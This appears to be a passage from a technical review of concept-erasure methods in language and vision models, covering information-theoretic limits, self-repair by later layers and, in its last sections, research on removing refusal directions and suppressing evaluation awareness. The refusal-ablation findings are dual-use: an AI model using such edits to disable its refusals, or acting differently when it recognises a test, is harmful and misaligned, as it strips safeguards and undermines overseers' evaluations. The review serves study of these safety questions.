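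Simai and colleagues tested this in a simulation where U had three coordinates. They gradually increased how strongly a four-valued concept depended on the first coordinate. A neural reader's accuracy on the concept stayed at chance, 25%, at every strength of dependence. As the dependence grew, the first coordinate became steadily harder to recover, while the two unrelated coordinates remained almost perfectly recoverable.

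After the autoencoder edited BERT's representations of biographies, classifiers predicted gender with about 56% accuracy, compared with 53.7% from always guessing the majority gender. A classifier predicted profession from the edited representations with about 74% accuracy. At the same level of gender leakage, profession accuracy with Obliviator was about 56%, or 61% when it also used profession labels. On Llama-3.2-1B, the autoencoder kept profession accuracy at about 81%, but gender accuracy was about 63%, well above the majority guess.

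The main readers were neural networks with five hidden layers. The table shows how three other kinds of reader did on BERT.

| Reader | Gender, biographies | Race, mention data | Race, sentiment data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority guess | 53.7% | 50.1% | 63.1% |
| Neural network, four layers | 55.6% | 52.9% | 64.1% |
| SVM | 54.3% | 56.0% | 63.8% |
| Nearest neighbors | 56.8% | 57.3% | 62.4% |

On the mention data, a simple rule that copies the labels of nearby points achieved more than twice as much excess accuracy as the network.

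Simai and colleagues also tested for dependence directly, by comparing the HSIC on held-out data with its values after shuffling the labels. They ran the test on 20 separate samples at a 5% significance level. With 1,000 examples per sample, it never rejected independence. With 5,000, it did so 13 times on the mention data and 10 times on the sentiment data. The codes therefore don't meet the theorem's condition of independence, although detecting the remaining dependence takes thousands of examples.

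### A check from the fairness figures

Published fairness results provide another check on Obliviator and MUtE. If an edited representation is independent of gender, any profession classifier trained on it must assign women and men to each profession at equal rates. Akbari and colleagues report that the gap in these rates, averaged over 28 professions, fell from 0.0204 to 0.0147 for BERT representations of biographies. If the average weights every profession equally, the remaining gaps add up to 0.41. Half of that, 0.21, is the total variation distance between the predicted professions of women and men, so someone who saw only the predicted profession could guess gender with about 60% balanced accuracy.

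Saillenfest's figures appear to be totals, since the starting value of 0.572 matches 28 times 0.0204. The total after MUtE is 0.391, which also implies about 60%. If these figures describe the same fully erased data as the probing results, training on professions revealed gender-related features that training on gender had not. On the mention data, by contrast, Obliviator reduced the average gap from 0.219 to 0.006, which is close to what independence requires.

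A language model may also be unable to use the edited vectors even when they give good accuracy on a separate task. When Simai and colleagues encoded the final-layer vectors of Qwen2.5-7B into their 512-number code and decoded them without changing the concept, the generated text became unusable. Its perplexity, a measure of how improbable the original model finds the text, was in the thousands, compared with 3.44 normally. A larger code, trained on more token positions, reduced the perplexity to about 11. For steering, they kept the original vector and added only the change that the decoder predicted. This preserved fluency but does not erase the concept.

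### What perfect erasure must lose

*Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* (2025) derives how much information any method could keep. It assumes finitely many possible representations, more of them than concept values, and no representation that occurs in two groups. If the edited representation Z carries no information about the concept A, then

I(X; Z) ≤ H(X | A).

When X determines A, as it does here, the right-hand side equals H(X) − H(A). Perfect erasure must therefore lose at least as many bits as the concept label contains, which is one bit for two equally large groups. In the four-point example, the points are equally likely, so X contains two bits. Projecting onto one coordinate keeps one bit, the most that perfect erasure allows.

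A deterministic map reaches the limit only if every group has the same list of probabilities, up to reordering. The map can then match each representation in one group with an equally probable one in every other group and send them all to the same output. The paper calls such a map a perfect erasure function. When the lists differ, the paper uses random maps to a common distribution and states that the limit cannot be reached.

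That last claim is too strong. Suppose group A takes two values equally often, and group B takes two other values with probabilities 0.9 and 0.1. The only deterministic map that hides the group is a constant. But a random map can use three outputs, with probabilities 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1 in both groups:

- A's first value always becomes output 1, and its second becomes output 2 four times in five and output 3 otherwise.
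- B's common value becomes output 1 or 2, in the ratio 5 to 4, and its rare value becomes output 3.

The output contains no information about the group, but anyone who also knows the group can recover the original value. With groups of equal size, the map keeps 0.73 bits, which is exactly the limit. The map works for the same reason that splitting points works in optimal-transport repair.

Overlap between groups is a more serious obstacle. In the earlier example, a single map must treat the values 0 and 2 alike, so it can keep at most 0.88 bits, although H(X | A) is 1.49 bits.

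The theorem counts the one bit lost from a vector with hundreds of coordinates, but it doesn't measure how usable the remaining information is. If all representations in a group are equally likely, matching them at random with those of another group satisfies the theorem perfectly. This would scramble the relationships between similar texts, and a classifier trained on the result could learn little. Saillenfest's method therefore favors maps that mostly shift the groups, which is meant to bring texts that differ only in the concept to the same point.

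Erasure also lowers task accuracy more when the concept is associated with the task. Akbari and colleagues varied this association in tweets represented by DeepMoji, a model trained to predict emojis. With no association, reducing classifiers' accuracy at predicting race to 55% lowered sentiment accuracy only from 75.4% to 74.5%. When 80% of happy tweets came from one group and 80% of sad tweets from the other, sentiment accuracy fell from 72.4% to 57.8%. With that association and equally large groups, a classifier using perfectly erased data must label the same share of each group's tweets happy, although the true shares are 80% and 20%. Its error rates in the two groups then add up to at least 60 percentage points, so its overall accuracy can't exceed 70%.

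Toxicity presents a similar problem. Simai and colleagues found that a prompt's topic alone predicted with 71.4% accuracy whether the prompt was toxic, where chance was 50%. Hiding toxicity completely would therefore also mean discarding some information about the topic.

### Could a representation hide a concept cryptographically?

Belrose and colleagues conjecture that erasing a concept against classifiers in general is intractable without knowledge of how the data arise, because the data could encode the concept cryptographically. Suppose each representation contains a long random string and one extra bit. The bit is the concept label, which a secure cipher flips or leaves unchanged depending on the string and a secret key. No classifier that anyone could feasibly train without the key would beat chance, because the bit looks like a fair coin toss in both groups. Yet the total variation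 distance between the groups is 1, because anyone with the key could identify the group every time.

A developer who has only samples can't distinguish this dataset from one in which the extra bit carries something harmless and useful. Deleting the bit would erase the concept, and someone who knew how the data arose could delete only that bit. But the developer has the same reason to suspect every other part of the vector, and deleting all of it leaves a constant. The difficulty is therefore erasing the concept while preserving the rest.

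This conjecture is about what data could contain, so the 2026 experiments don't refute it. They do suggest that gender, race and safety labels in ordinary language-model representations are far from this worst case. Methods given no information about a cipher reduce the accuracy of several kinds of classifier to within a few points of chance, often with moderate side effects. But Akbari and colleagues' single-network trial accidentally produced a mild version of the problem, when an edit hid gender from neural networks but an SVM could still detect it.

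The theorems are compatible with the conjecture because they assume the kind of knowledge that is necessary if the conjecture is true. Perfect erasure functions require knowing the groups' exact distributions, and MUtE's guarantee requires a perfect classifier for the concept. The autoencoder's theorem requires independence in the whole population, which no test on a sample can establish. In the cipher example, a kernel test without the key would find no dependence at any feasible sample size.

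An outsider without the key could not use such an encoding either. A model's later layers might be able to, because they are trained together with the layers that produce the representation, so their weights could contain the key.

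## Does erasure at one point hold for the rest of the model?

The guarantees described so far apply to a predictor that receives only the edited representation. The later layers of a language model usually receive more, because a transformer's attention lets each token position use information from others. If an edit removes a concept only at the last token of a request, the next layer can still get it from earlier tokens.

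### What a full cut contains

To protect everything downstream, an edit must cover a full cut, a set of points that every path from input to output passes through. In a standard transformer, the vectors of all token positions at one layer form a full cut. Qasim, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Residual Stream Is All You Need*, prove that the next-token probabilities depend on the input only through these vectors. Each layer computes its output from the vectors it receives and fixed weights, so one layer's vectors determine those of every later layer and the final output.

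While generating text, a model also stores intermediate results for earlier tokens, called keys and values, to avoid recomputing them. Qasim and colleagues show that these contain no information beyond what is in the vectors, because the model can recompute them exactly from the vectors. For an edited model, this is true only if the stored keys and values also come from edited vectors. If a developer turns on the edit partway through a conversation, later layers can still read the keys and values stored before the edit.

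Newly generated tokens need the edit too, because the unedited layers before the cut can carry the concept from the prompt to a new token's position.

Even editing every position may not stop later layers from recovering the concept, because everything downstream depends on all the vectors in the cut together. If the joint distribution of these vectors is the same in every group, the data processing inequality guarantees that later layers cannot recover the concept. Matching each vector's distribution across groups separately does not guarantee that the joint distribution matches.

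### The two-coin example

Let S and T be independent fair coins, each 0 or 1, where S is the concept to hide. One token position holds S xor T, which is 1 if the coins differ and 0 if they match. Another position holds T.

| S | T | First position (S xor T) | Second position (T) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Each position is 0 or 1 with equal probability whatever the value of S, so the total variation distance between the groups is zero at each position, and repairing the positions separately changes nothing. But the two positions match when S is 0 and differ when S is 1, so the distance for the pair is 1. A layer that reads both positions can therefore identify S every time. This is the four-point example with its two coordinates at different positions.

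Joint repair treats the two positions as one vector. It can match (0, 0) with (0, 1) and (1, 1) with (1, 0), then move each matched pair of points to its midpoint, (0, ½) or (1, ½). This hides S but erases everything in the second position. A developer could also repair the positions one after another, if each repair takes the earlier ones into account. The second position would then need the same distribution in both groups for every value of the first.

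Either approach requires far more data than repairing one vector. In a model with 4,096 coordinates per position, a 100-token prompt has 409,600, and the bound on fitting error discussed earlier was already impractical at twenty coordinates.

Linear erasure is easier to combine across positions. If the group means match at every position, they also match for the whole list, so the list linearly guards the concept. But the means must match at each position separately. Suppose a concept adds 1 to the first token's vector and subtracts 1 from the second's. These shifts cancel when the tokens are pooled, so an eraser fitted to the pooled tokens changes nothing, but a linear reader can still recover the concept by subtracting one position's vector from the other's.

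Models can also encode concepts at positions a developer might not check. Krishnan, Abdullah and Klakow (2024), in *On the Encoding of Gender in Transformer-based ASR Representations*, studied two speech-recognition models, Wav2Vec2 and HuBERT. These models divide a recording into short slices called frames, which serve as token positions. In the last four layers, linear classifiers could read the speaker's gender at the first and last frames but did little better than chance at the frames in between. The first and last frames often contain silence, so attention had probably moved the information there. An edit applied only to frames with speech would have missed it.

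### From one layer to the next

Linear guardedness at one layer may not hold at the next, even if the edit covers a full cut. In the two-group example, LEACE leaves a coordinate with mean zero in both groups but a standard deviation of 1 in one group and 3 in the other. Suppose the next layer contains a common type of neuron that outputs its input if positive and zero otherwise. Its average output is 0.4 in the first group and 1.2 in the second, so the difference in spread has become a difference in means. With a second neuron for negative values, the layer can compute the coordinate's distance from zero, and a threshold on that distance separates the groups as well as the best nonlinear reader did before the layer.

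Normalization can have the same effect. Most transformers rescale each vector to a standard length before passing it to a layer. Suppose group A is always at (1, 1), while group B is at (1, 3) or (1, −1) with equal probability. Both groups have mean (1, 1). After rescaling to a root mean square of 1, group A stays at (1, 1), but group B's mean becomes about (0.72, 0.17).

*Amnesic Probing* (2020) tested how much of a removed property later layers recover. It used INLP to remove part of speech from one layer of BERT, then trained classifiers on the layers after it. When the edit was at one of the first seven layers, these classifiers lost only 6 to 13 percentage points of accuracy compared with the unedited model. After edits at higher layers, they lost 17 to 46 points.

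This recovery has several possible explanations. INLP leaves nonlinear information in place, and the words remain partly identifiable, which is often enough to infer their part of speech. The edit also skipped BERT's special tokens, so the information could still pass through them. With each word masked, the pattern reversed, and part of speech became harder to recover after edits at lower layers than at higher ones.

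### Concept scrubbing

Since a layer can restore what an edit removed, *LEACE* proposes to erase the concept at every layer. Concept scrubbing works through the model in order:

1. Fit LEACE to the vectors entering the first layer and apply it.
2. Run the layer on the edited vectors.
3. Fit a new LEACE edit to the vectors entering the next layer, apply it, and continue to the last layer.

Fitting all the edits to the original model and then applying them together could fail, because each edit changes the vectors that later layers receive.

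Belrose and colleagues used this procedure to remove part of speech from seven language models. They fitted the edits on about four million tokens with automatically assigned tags and evaluated the models on another four million. The table shows the prediction loss for four of the models in bits per byte, where lower is better. Random erasure, the control, deletes the same number of randomly chosen directions. SAL is an earlier linear method that doesn't adjust for correlations between coordinates. The last column gives the loss of a baseline that predicts each token from its overall frequency alone.

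| Model | No edit | Random erasure | LEACE | SAL | Frequency baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B | 0.69 | 0.69 | 1.73 | 3.24 | 2.90 |
| LLaMA 30B | 0.62 | 0.62 | 1.96 | 3.16 | 2.90 |
| Pythia 1.4B | 0.70 | 0.72 | 2.25 | 3.44 | 2.66 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 0.64 | 0.66 | 3.57 | 4.17 | 2.66 |

The models clearly depended on the directions that LEACE removed, but it is less certain how much they depended on part of speech itself. LEACE and SAL both remove the linear information, yet SAL raised LLaMA 7B's loss about two and a half times as much as LEACE did, so part of the increase comes from the choice of edit. After LEACE, three of the four Pythia models did worse than the frequency baseline, which ignores context. Losing part of speech alone shouldn't do that, so the edits probably pushed the vectors into regions where the later layers don't work properly. The random control doesn't rule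 this out, because it matches the number of deleted directions but not the size of the change. A few random directions out of thousands usually contain little of the variation in the vectors.

The results also don't show that the models lost all information about part of speech, since the layers that receive the edited vectors are nonlinear. Belrose and colleagues also applied the edits to the normalized copy of the vector that each layer reads. This avoids the problem with rescaling, but a transformer layer adds its output to the original vector, so the unedited information also bypasses the layer. The next edit has to remove it again, and the procedure as described doesn't edit the path that bypasses every layer and leads directly to the output.

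Krishnan and colleagues scrubbed the speaker's gender from their two speech models and trained linear classifiers to detect it at the input and output of every layer. The classifiers were close to chance at each layer's input, just after the edit, but they recovered gender almost completely at the output of the early layers. The last two layers did not make gender recoverable again. A nonlinear classifier could also detect gender in the edited inputs, especially in the early layers, so the edit had left information about gender that the layers could use.

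The classifiers in this test used the average over all frames, and the edit was also fitted to the pooled frames, so neither would detect a difference that is positive early in a recording and negative later. On one dataset, scrubbing raised Wav2Vec2's word error rate only from 2.76% to 2.77%, but it raised HuBERT's from 2.07% to 2.90%, a relative increase of 40%.

A linear check cannot show that scrubbing removed all of a concept. *Analyzing the Inner Workings of Transformers in Compositional Generalization* (2025) scrubbed syntax from a translation model and checked the result with linear classifiers. It argues that the effect of nonlinear features should be negligible, partly because of how the model behaved once all the syntactic information was gone. That behavior suggests the model relied mainly on linear information, but later layers can turn leftover nonlinear information back into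 a linear form, as they did in the speech models.

### Compensation by later layers

Later layers can also restore a behavior after an edit removes one of the components that produce it. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, tested this on a 7-billion-parameter language model with 1,209 factual prompts. They replaced one attention layer's output with its output on a different prompt, then measured how much each later layer contributed to the score of the model's original top answer. In their examples, a later attention layer contributed more, and some feedforward layers that normally lower this score lowered it less. For edits to the middle layers, these changes together restored about 70% of the lost score.

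*Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (Rushing and Nanda, 2024) found similar compensation in several model families when single attention heads (the parallel units that make up an attention layer) were replaced. The compensation was usually incomplete, but it varied widely from token to token and sometimes exceeded the loss. Rushing and Nanda attributed perhaps 30% of it to normalization. Removing a component's output often shortens the vector, so rescaling it to the standard length amplifies what remains.

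Compensation doesn't require a backup mechanism that switches on after damage. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, explain it by components that oppose each other all the time. They studied four models that judged statements true or false, and found one or two neurons in each that carried more than half of the total effect on the answer. They varied the true-or-false signal in these core neurons by a factor λ, where 1 is normal, 0 means no signal and −1 is the reversed signal. Within this range, the contribution of a later component to the correct answer was close to a straight line:

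E(λ) = own + γλ.

"Own" is the component's contribution when the core signal is absent, and γ is how strongly the component responds to that signal. Suppose own is 1 and γ is −3. The component normally contributes 1 − 3 = −2, which works against the correct answer. Deleting the core signal raises its contribution to 1, which looks like a repair, even though own and γ have not changed.

Of the 81 later components tested, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of those slopes were negative. Lines fitted at three values of λ also predicted the contributions at values in between. The components were chosen because their weights were linked to words for truth or falsehood, so these proportions may not apply to a whole model. In this task, normalization explained at most 4.5% of the compensation examined.

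Layers often appear to oppose the layer before them. Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) found in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* that layers partly reverse what the previous layer wrote in five of seven model families. When the researchers doubled the previous layer's contribution, the next layer opposed it more strongly. When they removed it, some layers, especially early ones, wrote part of it back. They caution that complete removal puts a model in a state that never occurs in normal use.

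Experiments that delete a concept direction are closer to the edits discussed here. *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens* (2026) tested Ouro, a model that passes its vectors through the same layers several times. Deleting the direction of a concept in the prompt during only the second pass left all 42 answers unchanged, because later passes derived the concept again. Deleting ten directions during that pass left only 6 of the 42 unchanged. The larger edit may have worked because it also removed the information the model could use to rebuild the concept, or because it did more general damage.

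This is all consistent with the guarantee for a full cut. Later layers can restore a concept only from information that still reaches them, so compensation after an edit is evidence that some of that information reached them. Because later layers can compensate, a small change in behavior is poor evidence that the deleted component was unimportant.

### When the reader knows the task

The information needed to recover an erased concept can also come from outside the representation. In a version of the two-coin example from He and colleagues, the task label Y and the concept Z are independent fair coins, and the released representation is Y xor Z. The representation is independent of the concept, but anyone who also knows the task label can recover the concept. They use the term "conditional leakage" for the information about the concept that a representation adds to the task label. Later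 layers of a language model may be in a similar position, because other tokens often reveal the topic of a request. An edit could make harmfulness undetectable when all requests are pooled but leave it detectable among requests on the same topic.

Their proof that linear erasure cannot hide a concept both overall and within each task group splits the covariance into parts. Let q be the share of examples with Y = 1, and let p₁ and p₀ be the shares that have the concept among examples with Y = 1 and Y = 0. Write m₁ and m₀ for the mean edited representations of these two task groups, and c₁ and c₀ for the covariance between representation and concept within each. Then

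Cov(r(X), Z) = (1 − q)c₀ + qc₁ + q(1 − q)(p₁ − p₀)(m₁ − m₀).

If the concept is linearly guarded in the whole population, the left side is zero. If the task and the concept are associated, p₁ and p₀ differ, and if the edit keeps a linear task signal, m₁ and m₀ differ too. When both conditions hold, the last term is not zero, so c₀ and c₁ can't both be zero, and the concept remains linearly readable in at least one task group. If c₀ and c₁ are both zero instead, only the last term remains, and the concept is linearly readable in the whole population.

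Distributional erasure has the same conflict. Suppose the representation is independent of the concept within each task group. Its distributions among people with and without the concept are then mixtures of the same two task-group distributions in different proportions. These mixtures can be equal only if the two task groups have the same distribution, in which case the representation contains no information about the task.

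He and colleagues propose an alternative, task-conditional LEACE (TC-LEACE), which whitens the data, deletes the directions of c₀ and c₁ instead of the overall covariance direction, and reverses the whitening. Both labels are required for each example to fit the map, but not to apply it.

They tested it on the 19,237 chest X-rays described earlier, with collapsed lungs as the task and chest tubes as the concept. A tube was present in 39% of the images with a collapsed lung and 1% of the others. The scores below are the probability that a classifier ranks a random positive image above a random negative one, so 0.5 is chance. Detecting tubes from the diagnosis alone scores 0.886.

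| What the classifier predicts | Original | LEACE | TC-LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tube, from the representation alone | 0.934 | 0.804 | 0.857 |
| Tube, among patients with the same diagnosis | 0.870 | 0.771 | 0.767 |
| The same, linear classifier only | 0.822 | 0.606 | 0.624 |
| Collapsed lung, linear classifier | 0.907 | 0.731 | 0.865 |
| Collapsed lung, small neural network | 0.918 | 0.897 | 0.903 |

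An auditor who looked only at the first row would prefer LEACE, although the two methods leak about equally within a diagnosis. Neither stops nonlinear classifiers. LEACE mainly worsens linear classifiers for collapsed lungs, particularly on patients with a tube. Before the edit, collapsed lungs were easier to detect in these patients than in those without a tube (scores of 0.949 and 0.886), but afterward they were harder to detect (0.614 and 0.808). Collapsed lungs are common among patients with a tube, so equalizing the classifier's average scores across the two groups lowers theirs.

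TC-LEACE still left some linear leakage on new images, probably because only about 100 images of patients with a tube but no collapsed lung were available to estimate a direction in 768 coordinates. When He and colleagues fitted the edits to the released images themselves, a linear classifier that knew the diagnosis scored 0.502 and 0.483 in the two diagnosis groups after TC-LEACE, compared with 0.564 and 0.530 after LEACE. Estimation error therefore does not fully explain the leakage after LEACE. They also tested a method that, like Oracle LEACE, uses each image's label to subtract the difference in means. It made tubes easier for a neural network to detect within a diagnosis than in the original representations.

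A broader test of this pattern used 85 pairs of attributes from CelebA, a collection of labeled celebrity photographs. One attribute in each pair served as the task and the other as the concept. With four image models, classifiers given the task label still detected the concept after LEACE, with average scores of 0.86 to 0.90. Most of this leakage was nonlinear, since a linear classifier reached only 0.58 on representations from CLIP, one of the four models. The conflict between the two kinds of linear guardedness therefore explains little of the leakage, and the attributes in most pairs were only weakly associated anyway.

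TC-LEACE helped mainly where the association was strong. In the third of pairs with the strongest association, it removed about two thirds of the linear task loss that came from comparing people with and without the concept. In the third with the weakest association, it did slightly worse than LEACE. The average improvement over all 85 pairs was not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests.

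## What does removing the refusal direction remove?

Direction ablation became widely known in AI safety through work on refusal. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) examined 13 open chat models with up to 72 billion parameters and found in each a single direction on which refusal depended heavily. Removing it made the model much less likely to refuse harmful requests, and strengthening it made the model refuse harmless ones.

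The direction was the difference between the mean representations of harmful and harmless requests, so removing it ensures linear guardedness only at the layer and token position where those means were computed. A model that stops refusing after this edit may still be able to tell harmful requests from harmless ones. Later research on the geometry of refusal, and on what models still represent when they comply, gives several reasons to think so.

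### More than one direction

Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, searched for cones of directions that control refusal. Each cone contains every combination of a few perpendicular vectors with non-negative weights. They found cones with up to five dimensions in every model they tested from the Gemma 2, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 families. In cones with more dimensions, more of the directions had little effect. Larger Qwen models supported cones with more dimensions.

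These cones are consistent with the theorem that one direction is enough to erase a label with two groups, because the theorem is about linear information, while the cones describe how the model responds to an edit. Suppose harmful requests have the representation (1, 1), harmless ones have (0, 0), and the model refuses when the coordinates sum to more than 1.5. Deleting the first coordinate moves harmful requests to (0, 1), where the sum is 1 and the model no longer refuses, but the second coordinate still separates the two groups. Deleting any other direction between the two axes also leaves a sum of at most 1, so this model has a two-dimensional refusal cone. Only deleting the diagonal, which is the direction of the difference of means, moves the two groups to the same point.

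Something similar happens in real models. Wollschläger and colleagues found a refusal direction perpendicular to the difference of means. Deleting it can't directly change the gap between the means, but afterward the representations in later layers pointed less strongly along the difference of means. The researchers then found several directions that barely affect each other at any layer. Removing one of them reduced refusal more than removing a random direction did, although each new direction had less effect than the last. In Gemma 2 2B, removing one of these directions left the representations of harmful requests pointing along the difference of means almost as strongly as before, yet the model refused fewer of those requests.

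Refusals also differ by type. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026) compared eleven categories of refusal in three chat models with roughly 7 to 9 billion parameters. Some categories contained harmful requests. Others contained requests that were incomplete, exceeded the model's abilities or treated it as a person, and one contained harmless requests that models refuse by mistake. Each category had its own direction, computed as a difference of means. The cosine similarity between two categories' directions was typically 0.4 to 0.6, so removing one direction leaves 80 to 92% of the length of another. Some of this difference may be noise, since each direction was computed from only a few dozen prompts.

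After Joad and colleagues removed the safety direction, refusals of harmful requests collapsed, but refusal rates in the non-safety categories stayed at roughly 30 to 50%. A direction computed from a mixture of all eleven categories affected refusals much more broadly, which suggests that the categories share a component but also have their own. Strengthening almost any of the eleven directions made the models refuse both harmful and harmless requests, and the choice of direction mainly changed how they worded the refusal.

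*Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces* (2026) distinguishes two meanings of "linear". Refusal is causally linear if removing one direction changes the behavior, and representationally linear if one direction summarizes the relevant representations well. Refusal of harmful requests came close to both standards. Removing one direction lowered the refusal rate from 65% to 20%, and that direction captured about 80% of the variation among directions for different tasks. Mistaken refusals of harmless requests met neither standard, and the edit removed more correct refusals than mistaken ones.

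Part of a measured drop in refusals may be only a change in wording. *Refusal Register is Causally Steerable* (2026) separately disabled two sets of internal features in Gemma 2 9B. The first edit reduced refusals of harmful requests from 100% to 55%, while refusals of prompts about Gemma itself stayed at 100%. The second reduced refusals of prompts about Gemma to 35%, while refusals of harmful requests remained at 95%. But these rates came from a classifier that looks for typical refusal phrases. When a language model judged the answers to the prompts about Gemma, formal refusals had fallen only from 65% to 40%, and evasive answers had risen from 35% to 50%.

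### Separate signals for harmfulness and refusal

A model can represent that a request is harmful without refusing it. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (Zhao, Huang et al., 2025) compared chat models' representations at the last token of the request and at the last token of the whole prompt, which comes a few formatting tokens later, just before the answer begins. Harmful requests that the models accepted clustered with other harmful requests at the end of the request, but with accepted harmless requests at the end of the prompt.

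Zhao and colleagues also tested whether the two signals have different effects. They added a question to the end of harmless requests, asking whether the request could cause harm, and had the model answer "Certainly" or "No". Steering along the harmfulness direction changed the answer from "No" to "Certainly", while steering along the refusal direction usually left it at "No".

The second result is hard to interpret because "No" is also a typical refusal word. In a LessWrong discussion of *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, a reader asked whether a model that answers "No" is really refusing. The researchers replied that the refusal direction may mostly make the model produce refusal words. If so, steering along it would favor "No" whatever the model represents about harm. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) repeated the first test.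 Steering along a harm direction reversed 33% of the answers in Qwen2.5-14B and 23% in Llama-3.1-8B, but the Llama effect disappeared in a stricter comparison with random directions. The clustering result doesn't depend on this test.

Larger-scale evidence comes from models that lost some of their refusals through ordinary fine-tuning. In *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*, Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026) trained linear classifiers to separate harmful from harmless requests in eight chat models with 8 to 32 billion parameters. They then fine-tuned the models on harmless data, such as general instructions or math problems, and applied the classifiers unchanged to the 138 resulting models. In 84 of these, compliance with harmful requests had risen by at least 10 percentage points.

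The old classifiers worked as well as before at the last token of the request. They ranked a random harmful request above a random harmless one at least 99.8% of the time in every fine-tuned model, including one that complied with 91.7% of harmful requests. At the last token before the answer, the distance between the two groups' scores, relative to their spread, had shrunk to a median of 38% of its original size in models with weakened refusal and 87% in the others. An auditor who checked only this second token with the original threshold would have missed a median of 39% of harmful requests in the models with weakened refusal, and might have concluded that fine-tuning was erasing the distinction between harmful and harmless requests.

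The harmful and harmless requests came from different datasets, so the classifiers may have partly detected differences in style. Cao and colleagues found the same contrast with requests of matched length and with requests from new sources, although the classifiers were weaker on the new sources to begin with. A working classifier also doesn't show that the model uses the information. The results don't directly measure what remains after direction ablation, because these models were changed through fine-tuning.

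### What a change in refusal can prove

The data processing inequality explains why refusal rates are one-sided evidence about the information in a model's representations. Suppose a model refuses 90% of harmful requests and 5% of harmless ones. The model computes refusals from the representations in a full cut, so the total variation distance between the two groups' representations there must be at least 0.85. If an edit reduces both refusal rates to zero, this lower bound also falls to zero. But the actual distance can still be anything up to 1, because the representations can differ without affecting whether the model refuses.

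Linear guardedness doesn't guarantee that the behavior changes either, because later layers can still use nonlinear differences. For example, if a model represents harmless requests as 0 and harmful ones as −1 or 1, equally often, both groups have a mean of 0, so LEACE changes nothing. A later layer that triggers a refusal whenever this number is more than ½ from zero will still do so for every harmful request.

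Removing the refusal direction can change behavior unpredictably. When Reblitz-Richardson removed it from one layer's output in OLMo-3-7B, the model changed its decision on 50 of 100 harmful requests. It switched from complying to refusing on 33 and from refusing to complying on 17, so refusals increased overall. Removing random directions of the same size changed no decisions. *Harmfulness Propagation Dynamics* (2026) removed a harm direction at one layer of two chat models, and their refusal rate fell only from about 94% to about 60%. The remaining refusals may have relied on nonlinear information or on other layers and positions.

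Reblitz-Richardson also removed refusal directions from three models using a different, more effective method. The table shows how often each model refused held-out harmful requests and how accurately it judged 48 moral scenarios.

| Model | Refusal before | Refusal after | Moral judgment before | Moral judgment after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-3-7B | 57.5% | 0% | 75% | 79% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 100% | 0% | 88% | 81% |
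| Llama-3.1-8B | 90% | 47.5% | 75% | 60% |

After the edit, new classifiers could still detect moral content in all three models with 100% accuracy. This shows that the edit left other knowledge in place, but it doesn't show that information about harmfulness survived. In OLMo, the refusal direction was almost perpendicular to the directions for moral content, so removing it could have had little effect on them. Llama's moral judgments got worse, even though classifiers could detect moral content as well as before. Removing random directions of the same size left Llama's accuracy on these judgments at about 75%, so the damage was specific to the refusal direction.

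Matching the distribution of representations of harmful requests to that of harmless ones can also suppress refusal in open models. Suppressing refusal does not test the guarantee about removed information, because refusal may stop once the representations of harmful requests cross whatever boundary the later layers use, long before the two distributions coincide. Testing the guarantee would require training new nonlinear classifiers on the edited representations at a full cut.

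### Reasoning models

A reasoning model writes a chain of thought before it answers, so whether it refuses could be settled at many points. In *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?*, Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi (2025) had four open reasoning models generate several chains of thought for each request and several answers from each chain. Answers to the same request varied much less when they followed the same chain, so refusal was not always settled before the reasoning began. In GPT-OSS-20B, the chain almost completely determined whether the model refused.

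Yamaguchi and colleagues then removed refusal directions computed from either the end of the prompt or the chain of thought. Compliance with harmful requests rose in all four models, but less reliably than in earlier work on models without a chain of thought. The edits also typically lowered scores on harmless reasoning tasks by 5 to 30% of their original value. Removing a single direction therefore separated refusal from general abilities less well in these models.

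The written reasoning may be one cause. If a model writes that a request violates its rules, that sentence can influence later tokens even if an edit has weakened the original signal. But three of the four models learned to reason by imitating a larger model, and the models differ in size and safety training, so the experiment can't isolate the effect of reasoning.

Reblitz-Richardson obtained a more negative result for GPT-OSS-20B. Removing a direction taken from the end of the prompt turned only 4% of refusals into coherent compliance. Removing a direction averaged over the chain of thought eliminated 88% of refusals, but only because the model's text became incoherent, so a drop in refusals does not by itself show that a model is complying. The two papers used different requests and scoring methods, which may explain part of the disagreement.

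### Suppressing evaluation awareness

The same problem arises with evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested. Some models write in their chain of thought that a request looks like a test, and they tend to refuse more often in those cases. A developer might want to suppress this recognition so that tests better reflect how the model behaves in ordinary use. If refusals then fall, the model may have been refusing partly because it recognized the test, or the edit may have weakened refusal directly.

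Feng, Minegishi and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal Through Neuron-Level Intervention*, tried to separate these explanations. They identified neurons whose activity differed between sentences that mention a test and other sentences in the same chain of thought, then held those neurons at the level they usually have in the other sentences. Across four models and several benchmarks, between 12.6% and 51.8% of answers mentioned a test before the intervention, and at most 1.4% did afterwards. Accuracy on general tasks did not change.

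Feng and colleagues found that the edit also reduced refusals in QwQ-32B, an open reasoning model, even on questions where the model never mentioned a test, with or without it. The refusal rate on these questions fell from 56.5% to 46.4% with the edit, but only to 54.5% when they fixed the same number of random neurons. The loss of written remarks about testing can't explain this drop.

They then repeated the edit but preserved each edited layer's output along the refusal direction. Mentions of testing remained rare, and about half of the lost refusals came back. On one benchmark, they divided the total fall in refusals as follows:

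- Missing remarks about testing explained at most 4 to 10%, and the statistical uncertainty included zero.
- The neurons' direct contribution to the refusal direction explained 48 to 57%.
- The remaining 39 to 47% could come from weaker unspoken awareness or from other internal changes.

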